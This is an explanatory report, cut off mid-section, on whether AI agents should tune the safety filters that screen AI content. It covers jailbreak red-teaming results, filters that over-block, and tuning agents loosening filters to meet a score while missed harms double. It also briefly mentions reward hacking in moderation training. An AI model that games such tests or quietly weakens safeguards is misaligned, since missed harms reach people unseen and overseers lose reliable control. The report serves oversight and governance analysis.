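# Should AI agents be allowed to tune the safety filters that screen AI-generated content?

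## How safety filters work and what tuning one involves

A safety filter is an automated system, separate from the main AI model, that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks, flags or passes them. Companies use these filters because the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests can fail. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model answers anyway. A filter applies a written policy that separates, say, college chemistry homework from instructions for making a nerve agent. No filter applies it perfectly. It may block or flag harmless content, which is called a false positive, or let harmful content through, which is called a missed harm.

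Somebody then has to find the mistakes and change the filter. People used to do all of that work, but AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code and databases, now do part of it. A tuning agent is an AI agent that diagnoses a filter's errors and drafts or makes changes to its rules, settings, code or training data. Whether companies should let a tuning agent apply its changes or only propose them depends a good deal on how filters work and what happens when somebody changes one.

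### Classifiers trained on examples

The older kind of filter is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Engineers gather thousands of items, each labelled with the decision the filter ought to make, and a training process adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its decisions match the labels. The finished classifier scores each new item, and the filter acts when the score passes a threshold. The classifier learns to judge items by their resemblance to past examples. It doesn't contain the labelling policy in a form that anyone could read or edit, so when the policy changes, the labels go out of date. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, recalls that relabelling by people took weeks or months. Willner once headed trust and safety at OpenAI and is now a co-founder of Zentropi, a start-up that sells an alternative, so he has some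 interest in portraying the older method as slow.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the fullest figures for a filter of this kind at production scale. The filter, Constitutional Classifiers++, guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the approach relies on synthetic training examples generated from a "constitution", a document of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with.

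*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter. First, a linear probe scores every conversation, using very little compute because it works on internal signals that the main model already produces as it writes. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier that needs more compute examines the answer together with the question, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). The probe can be oversensitive because it only sends conversations to the second stage and cannot refuse them itself. For a month from 1 December 2025, the team ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

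Anthropic calls that last number the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, rightly or wrongly, so it is an upper limit on wrongful refusals. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first system. But the paper's comparison table gives 0.073% for the previous-generation design that the team re-tested, so most of the drop does not seem to come from the new architecture.

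The evidence on missed harms is of a different kind. It comes from hired attackers, who made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, a single method that would have drawn detailed answers to all eight test questions. That is a strong result, but it measures resistance to people who were trying to break the filter and doesn't show how many harmful conversations got through during the month of real traffic. A company can count its refusals automatically, but it has to find missed harms before it can count them.

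### Filters that read the policy

The newer kind of filter is a language model that receives written rules, called its policy text, along with the content and decides whether the content breaks them. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind that Zentropi released openly. It has 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The model, also called CoPE, takes any policy and any piece of text and returns only a 1 if the text meets the policy's criteria or a 0 if it does not. The policies follow a standard layout, with a definition of the harm, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples.

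The difficulty in building such a model is getting it to apply the policy it is given, because language models already have a general concept of hate speech and tend to apply that instead. To address this, the CoPE team wrote many versions of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, and trained the model on the same content labelled under every version. A slighting remark about an ethnic group, for example, might violate a broad hate-speech policy but be acceptable under one that forbids only threats of violence. Because the same text can have opposite labels, the model cannot succeed by learning what hate speech generally looks like and has to use the policy.

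Two measures show how well this worked. Precision is the share of a filter's flags that are right, and recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. (F1, a common summary score, is the harmonic mean of the two.) On the team's hate-speech test, CoPE reached 89% precision and 93% recall, while GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI, reached 97% and 78%. CoPE did worst on harassment, with 69% precision and 78% recall. On the same test, GPT-4o had 100% precision and 17% recall, which means it never flagged a harmless message but missed 83 of every 100 harassing ones.

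An operator can change what CoPE blocks by editing its policy document, without collecting new labels or retraining anything. The new rule applies from the next item onward. In January 2026 Willner wanted a filter to catch requests to undress real people in photographs, after users had used the chatbot Grok to do this on a large scale. He described what he wanted to catch and gave some examples, and Zentropi's system drafted the policy. The first solid draft took thirty minutes, and refining the edge cases took another thirty.

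Policy-reading filters have drawbacks too. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes OpenAI's own, a model that interprets a developer's policy as it classifies content. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, therefore suggests using fast filters for most traffic and slower, more deliberate ones for the hard cases. CoPE needs only one quick pass per item, which removes much of the speed problem. However, the team tested it only in English, and the method needs rules clear enough that people applying them separately would nearly always agree.

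Both kinds of filter begin with a written text, including Anthropic's trained classifier. If engineers add a sentence to Anthropic's constitution, they must generate new examples and retrain the classifier before the change takes effect, whereas a new sentence in a CoPE policy takes effect once someone saves it.

### The parts that can change

The threshold is the simplest thing to tune. Raising it makes the filter block less, which reduces false positives but lets more harmful content through. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds to match a refusal rate they considered tolerable, 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in the research dataset WildChat.

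Policy text can be tuned in far more ways. Someone can redefine a term, add an exception, swap the borderline examples, or move a section. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) found in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that general language models apply a policy's categories in order and don't consider later categories once content fits an earlier one, so moving a category up pulls more content into it. They also found that when a hate-speech policy didn't explicitly list the protected groups, models overlooked some groups, such as those defined by gender, or protected groups nobody had intended, such as hobbyists. An edit that looks like tidying can therefore change how content is classified, and a reviewer who reads only the wording may not see which decisions it affects.

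The equivalent for a trained classifier is its training data, where somebody can add, remove or relabel examples. Ordinary code around either kind of filter determines which text reaches it, how the scores combine, and whether a flag leads to a refusal, a second check or a human reviewer.

These parts depend on one another. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for the second version of CoPE (May 2026), warns that thresholds chosen for the old model will not carry over, because the new one is on average more confident in its answers, and that policies written for the old model may need rewording. On Zentropi's own test for sexual content, precision fell from 0.98 with the old model to 0.69 with the new text-only one, while recall rose from 0.93 to 0.98. Zentropi advises customers to write a policy that better matches their labelled examples. Upgrading the underlying model can therefore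 change a filter's behaviour even if the rules stay the same, and it creates more tuning work.

### How AI came into the drafting

People have used language models to improve policy text since at least August 2023, when OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* described a process for doing so. Policy experts wrote a guideline and used it to label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then read the guideline and labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, looked for the ambiguous wording that had caused the disagreement, and clarified it. They repeated this until they were satisfied with the guideline. OpenAI said the process reduced months of work to hours. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that GPT-4 at the time outperformed moderators with light training but not experienced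 ones.

The CoPE team later automated more of the loop. A language model reworded a draft policy without changing its meaning, and an AI labelling tool applied both versions to the same content. The team then examined by hand the items that received different labels, each of which pointed to an ambiguous phrase. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. In both procedures, people used AI to find unclear wording, then decided themselves what it should mean.

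### The jobs in a change, and who does them

Any change to a filter involves six jobs, whoever does them. The first is to diagnose the problem by collecting wrong decisions and working out what caused them. The second is to write the change. The third is to test it by running the old and new versions on a labelled test set, a collection of examples marked with the decision the filter should make. A good tester also keeps a held-out set of labelled examples that the writer of the change has never seen, because a rule fitted closely to known examples can fail on new ones. Willner said he had not tried his undressing filter on a second set of data and expected it to do somewhat worse there.

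The next job is approval. Some teams approve changes by judgement, and others use an acceptance test, which is a rule for deciding from the measured results whether to keep a proposed change. The team then releases the new version, either everywhere at once or as a staged release, which begins with a small share of traffic and widens only if results hold. The last job is audit, in which someone later checks what happened. The auditor needs an audit trail, which is a record, protected from later alteration, of who changed what, on what evidence and with whose approval.

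Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or agent can both make a change, such as writing a new filter rule, and approve it. This minimum division can be a weak check if the writer also chose or labelled the test examples or set the acceptance test, because the approver then relies on evidence the writer controls. A stricter division gives testing to a third party and keeps the audit trail where neither the writer nor the approver can alter it.

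With trained classifiers, some of this separation came about by accident. A policy team wrote the rules, labellers applied them to examples, and machine-learning engineers retrained the model, so several groups handled a change before it reached users. Willner sees it as a benefit that policy-reading filters let policy writers run the whole process and free engineers for other work. This is faster, but it removes hand-offs that gave other people a chance to object, so a company that wants such a check now has to add one deliberately. The need for a check is more pressing with a tuning agent, which could in principle do all six jobs in one run.

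### A worked example

Suppose a company's model produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 950 of these but also wrongly blocks about 5,000 harmless outputs, or 0.05% of the total, close to the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. This filter is excellent by most standards, but only 16% of the outputs it blocks are harmful. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on them produces far more wrong blocks than right ones.

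A tuning agent studies the blocked outputs, finds that most are harmless, and adds an exception to the policy text. The exception halves the number of false positives, but it also lets some harmful outputs through, so the number of harmful outputs the filter catches falls to 900.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught | 950 | 900 |
| Missed harms | 50 | 100 |
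| False positives | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Precision | 16% | 26% |
| Recall | 95% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Total errors | 5,050 | 2,600 |

Precision, F1 and total errors all improve a great deal, so the edit would pass an acceptance test based on any of them, even though the number of missed harms has doubled. Recall falls from 95% to 90%, which is easy to mistake for a small loss.

The edit spares 2,500 people a wrongful block each day but lets through 50 more harmful outputs, or one for every 50 wrongful blocks removed. That ratio may be sensible if the harmful outputs are crude insults, but it would be reckless if they are instructions for growing a pathogen. Measurements cannot determine which ratio is acceptable, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is. Somebody has to make that judgement before it can be included in an acceptance test.

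Wrongly blocked requests are also easier to notice than harmful content that gets through. People whose harmless requests are blocked complain, and a tuning agent works from those complaints. Someone who asked for harmful content and got it has no reason to report it, and 50 extra cases among 10 million are very hard to find by sampling. An agent that learns mainly from complaints will therefore see many reasons to loosen the filter and few to tighten it.

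### Loosening a real filter: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately broad filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter fires, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but most questions about biology or chemistry triggered one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

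Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail the benign uses it should allow, took comments from internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. It then verified that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, where dual-use means the work could serve either medicine or weapons. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks to the older model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the older model.

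The 85% is the drop in all fallbacks, meaning requests that the filter diverts, rightly or wrongly. These correspond to total blocks in the worked example. Most of the drop probably came from fewer false positives, but the figure does not separate those from correct diversions. Anthropic did not publish a rate of missed harms from before or after the change, and gave only a general assurance about the harmful outputs caught.

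Many of the original false positives were also intentional. Anthropic describes a safety margin of requests that the filter blocks even though they are very likely benign, because people seeking weapons know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A tuning agent working from labels of "harmless" and "harmful" would count every block inside that margin as an error unless it was told the margin was intentional. The width of the margin can also change with the model. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of that model's greater cyber capabilities, though it still expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

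Anthropic uses "we" throughout its account of the biology update when describing who did the tuning. It does not say that an AI agent diagnosed the errors or wrote the new rules, and it does not say who approved the release.

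## What agents already do in trust-and-safety teams

Trust-and-safety teams deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content on a company's service. Some now use AI agents to investigate suspicious accounts, summarise evidence, label content and, in narrow areas, act against spam. At least one company sells an agent that proposes edits to a filter's policy text, and the customer accepts or rejects each edit.

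Most trust-and-safety teams moderate what users post, while this report concerns what AI models write. The difference matters little for written policies, because a filter that takes a written policy as input can apply it to a forum post or a chatbot's answer. It matters more for rules for catching spam rings, because those rules depend on account and device data as much as on text.

### ROOST's template

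ROOST has published a template for dividing safety work among agents with different powers. In *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*, Shen, Raghunandan and colleagues warn that teams commonly give agents too much latitude. The group includes staff of ROOST, Block (payments), Discord (chat) and Notion (workplace software). They expect an agent with broad access to data, open-ended authority and unrestricted tools to make mistakes and produce results that no one can justify. They recommend setting each agent's job, tools and playbook (its written procedure) together. They call this combination a persona and think three personas cover most safety work.

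An investigation agent can read data about accounts, posts and the links between them, but it has no enforcement tools and hands its case to someone else to decide. An assistant agent works from when a human reviewer opens a case until the reviewer reaches a verdict. It summarises the evidence and may suggest rules or point out gaps in the policy, but it never enforces. A production agent can enforce, with write access to a single type of decision. It acts only when its confidence is high and escalates anything ambiguous, and the team continuously samples and monitors its actions.

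In the template's example, a reviewer flags a promotional comment under a popular post, and the investigation agent has to work out whether it came from a lone spammer or a coordinated ring. It collects the other comments in the same space, looks for near-copies, lists the accounts that wrote them and checks those accounts' reputations and devices. If the evidence supports a ring, the agent records the accounts as a cluster, opens a case and sends it to the review queue, and a person can check every step.

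Nothing in that example changes a filter. Later in the template, however, Shen and colleagues have the investigation agent write a detection rule for Osprey, ROOST's open-source rules engine, where a team can test the rule and track its versions. The agent then does two of the six jobs in a change, diagnosing the problem and writing the fix. The template doesn't specify who approves the rule or what test result is good enough. A cautious team would probably treat a live rule as a form of enforcement, so an agent without enforcement tools could draft the rule but not activate it. Another team could let the rule go live automatically once it passed the tests, which the template doesn't clearly exclude.

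This is a gap because a rule can do more damage than a single decision. A bad rule repeats its mistake on every comment that matches, whereas a production agent that wrongly removes a comment has made one mistake, which sampling may find. Yet the template sets its most detailed limits (one decision type, high confidence, continuous sampling) for the agent that makes single decisions.

In the template, production agents' decisions go into Coop, ROOST's tool for managing and reviewing cases. A disagreement with a human expert can trigger a "recalibration", but Shen and colleagues do not say whether a person or an agent does this. When an investigation agent finds a kind of abuse that fits no existing category, it sends the case to a separate queue, and the team may then update its list of harms.

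### What Block and Notion run

Block uses an agent to help produce labels. Its existing internal tools assemble a limited set of evidence about a case, and the agent turns that evidence into a structured summary for a reviewer. The agent makes no policy decisions, cannot widen its own access and does not replace the analyst's judgement. Shen and colleagues report that reviewers get usable summaries much faster, that labels have become more consistent and that the evidence behind each recommendation is easier to see. They give no figures for speed or accuracy.

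That role is modest, but an agent that shapes the labels can influence a filter without editing it. The main protection against the agent's errors is the analyst who reviews each label.

Notion has all three personas in production. Its investigation agents triage alerts and scan logs, doing in a few minutes what used to take a person an hour. Its assistant agents track abuse cases, make sure someone follows up on them, and spot new product features that might create safety problems. Its production agents have limited write access and respond to spam and phishing in narrow, high-confidence situations. The account gives no error rates and doesn't describe the assistant agents suggesting rules, although the template would allow them to.

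Neither company describes an agent that edits policy text or thresholds. Both accounts come from an article that the companies' employees helped write, and ROOST has its own tools to promote, so the article is better evidence that the companies use these agents than that the agents work well. A Discord employee also contributed, but the article describes no agents at Discord.

### Musubi's policy optimizer

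Musubi, a start-up founded in 2023, comes much closer to selling a tuning agent. Its customers include social networks, dating apps, marketplaces and AI companies that run models for developers. The agent tunes a product called PolicyAI, which Google's *Gemini AI empowers Musubi to build a new era of online trust* describes. PolicyAI sends content and the customer's written policy to one of Google's Gemini models, which returns a label, a severity score and its reasoning.

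The fullest description of the optimizer is ZenML's *AI-Powered Trust and Safety Toolkit with Custom Model Training and Adaptive Moderation* (2026), an entry in a database of case studies on companies' use of language models. The customer supplies a labelled test set, which Musubi calls a golden set. The optimizer runs the current policy on it and analyses the errors. It then suggests edits to the policy and corrections to examples the customer may have mislabelled. The user accepts or rejects these suggestions, and the system tests the result against the golden set before starting another round.

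The optimizer therefore does the diagnosis, drafting and testing, and the customer approves. Product Talk's *Beyond Black Box Scores*, the notes to a podcast interview with three Musubi employees, presents the benefit as letting customers improve their policies without a data scientist. That saves money, but it also removes the person most likely to ask whether an improved score means the filter works better.

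Label corrections make it harder to tell how much a policy edit improved the filter. Suppose a golden set has 200 posts and the filter disagrees with the label on 20 of them, for a score of 90%. The optimizer suggests correcting eight labels and making one policy edit, which fixes six of the other errors. If the user accepts everything, the score rises to 97%. The corrections may all be right. ZenML reports that the Musubi team regards many golden sets as really "silver" because of their inconsistencies and gaps. But to measure the edit's effect, the user also has to score the old policy on the corrected labels. It would get 94%, so the edit added three points and the label corrections added the other four.

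Musubi has built other checks on the test data. One tool checks whether a golden set represents the customer's real traffic and warns when large categories of content are missing. Another uses a reasoning model when a human moderator and the AI disagree about a post. The model reads both decisions alongside the policy and judges between them. This can reveal moderators' mistakes, but it also gives a model some influence over which answer counts as correct.

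The Musubi team recognises that an optimizer may fit its policy too closely to the golden set (overfitting). According to ZenML, the team is experimenting with a second agent that checks the optimizer's recommendations for overfitting. Because this is still an experiment, customers should not count it as a safeguard yet. Whether one AI can independently check another is a separate question.

A held-out set tests for overfitting more directly, and Musubi does something similar elsewhere in its product. It withholds a share of content from automated action, sends it to human moderators and compares their decisions with the AI's. Only 10 to 100 of these comparisons a day can provide enough confidence in a model to let it make thousands more decisions automatically. ZenML does not say that the policy optimizer uses these comparisons to test its edits.

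A related problem arises when engineers train a moderation model instead of editing its instructions. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many safety policies do not provide a verifiable right answer to reward. This leaves the training open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. An optimizer that edits policy text isn't being trained as it works, but it also works to raise a score that only approximates what the customer wants.

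The published performance figures do not establish how well the optimizer works. Musubi reports F1 scores of 90–95% in three recent pilots and says its system often outperforms human moderation teams. These are vendor claims, published on the website of Musubi's model supplier, about how well the system classifies content. They do not compare policies before and after optimisation. Neither Google nor ZenML reports what share of suggestions users reject or how accepted edits perform on new content.

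PolicyLM, another Musubi product, is a small classifier with 1 billion parameters that can score text against a customer's own categories. *PolicyLM-1B*, the model's page on the hosting service Baseten, cautions that editing a single rule does not reliably change the verdict, because the model decides mostly from the content and does not read each clause closely. An agent could add a sensible exception to such a filter and have almost no effect on what it blocks, so every edit needs a test. CoPE's training was meant to prevent this problem, and the much larger Gemini models may not share it. Musubi also advises customers to send PolicyLM's flags to review and to keep a person or a stronger model involved in bans and takedowns.

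### A new filter in an hour

The undressing filter that Willner made in an hour with Zentropi's system is a more direct example, since it screens requests to an AI model. But he was writing a new filter rather than repairing one already in use.

Willner did not want to read large numbers of undressing requests, so he used a prototype agent to find examples of what people had typed. The filter Zentropi's system drafted covered some patterns he had not specified. According to Willner, it handles euphemisms, hypothetical questions, technical image-editing terms and several languages, and it ignores requests to create a new picture of a fictional character.

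The hour does not include all the work or an independent test. Willner spent longer experimenting with the agent that found examples than drafting the policy. He reports that the filter performs well on those examples, which came from the social network X, but he gives no precision or recall and had not tried a second dataset. Checking his claim that the filter avoids over-blocking would require testing it on many ordinary photo-editing requests, and he does not report such a test.

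AI tools gathered examples and wrote the first draft, while one person set the aim, judged the result and published it. This is good evidence that drafting now takes little work. A company deploying the filter to millions of users would still have most of the testing to do.

### Where people still write the rules

Pinterest has engineers edit its moderation prompts, and *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks in detail. Policy experts write the policy, and specially trained reviewers label a golden set, which the company uses to judge both human moderators and language models. Engineers then change a model's prompt, test it on the golden set and repeat until it meets an exit criterion, such as beating a single non-expert reviewer by a stated margin.

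To compare prompts for adult content, the team gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, one prompt aimed at balanced performance and another aimed at few false positives. Compared with a single non-expert reviewer, the balanced prompt caught 13.5 percentage points more of the violating content, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. The cautious prompt caught 10.3 points less than the reviewer, and its false positive rate was 0.5 points lower. Changing only the wording of the prompt therefore changed the share of violating content that was missed by almost 24 points.

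The test set had a roughly even mix of violating and acceptable content, unlike real traffic, and Pinterest's production systems combine several models. The comparison is still a useful warning about tuning agents, because an agent told to reduce false positives could have written the second prompt and met its target.

Tian and colleagues also have a good method for seeing what a policy change does. Before anyone alters a prompt, the expert reviewers relabel the golden set under the new policy. The team then compares the old and new labels to see which items have switched between acceptable and violating, because an edit's wording may not reveal which decisions it affects. After that, the team tests its models and moderators against the new labels.

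The team regularly runs two checks for later deterioration. One tests the model on newly added examples to find out whether content has changed in ways that the prompt does not handle. The other reruns the same prompt on the same old examples, so that a change in the results points to a technical fault. However, engineers test many prompts on the same golden set, which can lead to overfitting. New examples offer some protection, but the team does not describe a held-out set hidden from the engineers.

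Pinterest shows similar caution when measuring how common harmful content is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which the team uses an expert-reviewed policy description and launches a measurement only after the model and prompt meet a minimum standard on expert labels. A tuning agent could take over the engineers' work in this system without taking over the experts' labeling or setting the standard, but Pinterest has not reported using one this way.

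Reddit's optional Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Volunteer moderators choose whether the system flags suspected violations for review or removes the posts automatically. Reddit had tested the tool in more than 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later that year. The AI has considerable discretion over individual posts, but people write the rules and the AI does not change them.

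Several vendors sell tools for editing policies by hand. Moonbounce's *Policy Editor* lets a person write a policy and test it against a labelled dataset. Clavata's *Refining Policies After Testing* tells users to test an edit on the specific lines it should affect, then re-run the whole dataset in case the edit has made something else worse. Checkstep describes staff changing a policy's wording or threshold and checking how this affects precision on a sample, a measure that would not by itself reveal missed harms.

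A Checkstep blog post also reports that Discord's automated detection of child sexual abuse material permanently banned about 8,200 accounts over two months because of grid-like images such as chessboards. Human reviewers cleared some of the users, but their decisions never reached the system that enforced the bans, and nobody noticed. The failure involved decisions about accounts, not edits to rules, but a reviewer's rejection of an agent's edit could also have no effect if the software that releases the edit doesn't wait for the reviewer's answer.

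### What AI companies have described

OpenAI has published code that tunes safety filters unattended, although the tuner is a fixed script, not an AI agent. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide produced with the technology company Altimetrik, builds an assistant for a fictional private equity firm and adds filters to it. The script runs the filters on labelled examples and compares their precision and recall with targets of 90%. If a filter falls short, the script moves its threshold by 0.05 and tests it again. It repeats this for up to five rounds, without a person approving the changes, and then saves the final settings.

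The demonstration started with thresholds of 0.95, which OpenAI had deliberately set too high, and used 16 test prompts, eight of them jailbreaks. At first, the jailbreak filter caught six of the eight. After one reduction, to 0.90, it caught all eight and flagged none of the clean prompts. The script worked as it should, but eight jailbreaks are far too few to show that a filter is reliable.

The second filter, for off-topic questions, scored zero for both precision and recall, so the script lowered its threshold, which makes a filter stricter. The scores stayed at zero, and the script lowered the threshold again every round until it ran out of rounds at 0.70. It then saved that setting along with the jailbreak filter's successful one. OpenAI had said the script saves new settings "when metrics improve", but only the jailbreak filter's metrics had improved.

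The test data probably caused the problem. The sample entries in the guide record only whether the jailbreak filter should fire, so the test set seems to have contained no prompts labelled as off-topic. If so, recall for the off-topic filter could not rise above zero, and the test counted a false positive each time that filter fired. The log shows that it fired repeatedly. The script treated the zero recall as missed detections and made the filter block more, when the right response was to stop and fix the test set.

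Here the mistake would have blocked more legitimate questions, and the script had kept a backup of the old settings. A version that prioritized precision would presumably have raised the threshold instead, and the test set had no off-topic prompts to show what the filter would then have missed. An AI agent might have noticed the problem with the data, but there is no evidence either way in the demonstration. Following the guide's own advice to include roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples for each filter would have prevented the error.

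The table compares the cases in which somebody, or something, changes a filter's rules or settings.

| Case | Finds the errors | Writes the change | Tests it | Approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOST's template | Agent | Agent | Not specified | Not specified |
| Musubi's optimizer | Agent | Agent | Agent | Customer |
| Zentropi's undressing filter | One person | AI tool, then the same person | The same person | The same person |
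| Pinterest's prompts | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers, using experts' labels | Team, using a preset standard |
| OpenAI's demonstration | Script | Script | Script | Script |

Meta has AI systems that enforce its content rules, which is a different job from editing them. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts that they should leave up. Both accounts could be true, since accuracy can improve on average while getting worse on difficult posts.

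Employees also said that some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or even half of their former size, which affects who would be left to review a tuning agent's work. Requiring people to approve an agent's edits is a much weaker safeguard if the company has dismissed those who understood the policy.

Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 update describes a filter change but doesn't attribute any of it to an agent. Google's article about Musubi covers a customer's product, not the filters around Gemini. None of these accounts describes an AI company letting an agent rewrite the company's live filter, although a company could do that without mentioning it.

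### Evidence from outside the companies

The accounts of Block, Notion, Musubi and Zentropi rest on what the companies or their staff have said. ZenML is a third party, but its article summarises Musubi's description without testing the product. Pinterest's evidence is stronger because it includes the method and a detailed comparison, though the company measured its own systems.

Independent researchers have been more sceptical that policy text can easily replace other forms of control. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that prompting a general-purpose model with a policy is not stable enough on its own. Users can get round the policy with hidden or misleading instructions, and the software around the model can affect how it behaves. The paper says the method appeals largely because it seems easy to set up and oversee, and calls for thorough evaluation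 and other governance measures. It critiques filters that follow prompts and does not test agents that edit those prompts, but evaluation is even more necessary when an agent can change a prompt in seconds.

Outsiders can sometimes detect when a company changes its rules without announcing it. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of published evidence, cites AI Watchman, a 2025 project that has detected such changes by tracking which requests different families of models refuse. This tracking can show when a model's behaviour changed, but only the company's own records can show whether an agent wrote the change and who approved it.

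## Three views on how much authority the agent should have

Companies that use agents to tune their filters have mostly left the final decision to a person, though not everyone thinks this is necessary. On one view, an agent may change a live filter on its own as long as it stays within fixed limits and its changes pass automated tests. On a second view, the agent diagnoses problems and drafts changes, and a person decides whether to approve them. On a third view, the agent should not be able to change certain safety rules at all, whoever approves its other changes. A company can combine this third view with either of the others.

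Few people have argued for any of these positions about content filters specifically. Most of the arguments come from researchers who build self-revising guards for AI agents or scholars who study how online platforms govern their users.

### The case for unattended changes

Attackers can reword a request in seconds, while a company may take weeks to respond. Anthropic needed several weeks to revise its biology filter, even though the change was planned. Suppose a new trick gets 100 extra harmful outputs a day past a filter. A two-week wait for approval would let 1,400 through, whereas an agent that drafts, tests and releases a fix within an hour could stop nearly all of them. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the guards around AI agents: a guard that engineers finalize before release cannot learn from anything that happens afterwards.

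Delay also does harm when the filter blocks too much. On a social network, a moderator can restore a post that software removed by mistake. But a chatbot shows its answer at once, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that no human moderator is involved at that moment. A filter that wrongly blocks a kind of question will keep doing so until someone changes it. The same paper cites audits which found that moderation systems are more likely to wrongly flag content about people's identity, so delay harms some groups more than others.

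*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* notes that one hope behind using language models for moderation is to relieve the strain on moderators' mental health. Requiring a person to approve every edit would undo some of that relief, because reviewers who take the job seriously would have to look at some of the content themselves to judge whether the filter was right to let it through.

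Abdulkadir (2025) comes close to stating the first view in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. He argues that product teams already let software search for a model's best technical settings, and that safety guardrails "can and should be treated the same way". He put safety instructions and a filter around a small model and had a standard search program look for the best of 48 combinations. The program found settings about as good as an exhaustive search did, in roughly an eighth of the time. However, it was choosing from a short list of existing options, whereas a tuning agent writes new rules.

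### Rules written by an agent

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, tested whether an agent can write a usable policy from a one-sentence definition of a kind of harm. Their agent, Deep Policy Research, writes search queries, reads the results and extracts rules, each with a supporting quotation. It then drops rules that are too vague, merges duplicates and sorts the rest under headings. The agent uses these headings to find where the policy is thin and plan its next searches. It runs this loop three times.

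The team scored each policy by giving it to a small language model and measuring how well the model sorted harmful from harmless text. On an OpenAI benchmark covering five kinds of harm, one small model had an average F1 of 0.752 with the one-sentence definitions alone and 0.792 with the agent's policies. Another rose from 0.810 to 0.831. Policies from OpenAI's general research agent, which worked from the same definitions, scored 0.776 and 0.800. The agent's gains are modest, and they don't show how it compares with an expert.

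A second test used an expert-written policy for screening advertisements from Taboola, an advertising company whose staff took part in the study. The team replaced one section of the policy at a time with the agent's version.

| Kind of advertisement | F1 with no section | F1 with the agent's section | F1 with the experts' section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.714 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Exploitative | 0.793 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
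| Offensive | 0.714 | 0.786 | 0.893 |
| Problematic financial claims | 0.500 | 0.597 | 0.833 |

On average, the agent's sections produced a little under half the improvement that the experts' sections did. They nearly matched the experts on misleading and exploitative advertisements but fell far behind on financial claims. Wu and colleagues attribute this to compliance language and disclaimers specific to the company, which an agent can't find on the open web. An agent with access to the company's own past decisions might do better, but they did not test one.

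Deep Policy Research also wrote its policies from scratch, and none of them were deployed. Evidence on agents that repair a safety system already in use comes from a related field.

### Guards that revise themselves

Several research groups have built systems in which one AI agent revises the guard that checks another agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. These guards do not screen text for harmful content.

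In SafeCoEvo, the revising agent reads a record of each finished task and the benchmark's evaluation of it. It may edit five kinds of file: general instructions, lessons from past tasks, step-by-step procedures, lessons about permissions, and a policy for interpreting the guard's warnings. It cannot edit the evaluator, the main model or the program code, and it may add a procedure only after seeing the same failure in at least three tasks. Software checks the format of each edit but does not test it by rerunning old tasks, so the edit applies to the next task before anyone has measured its effect.

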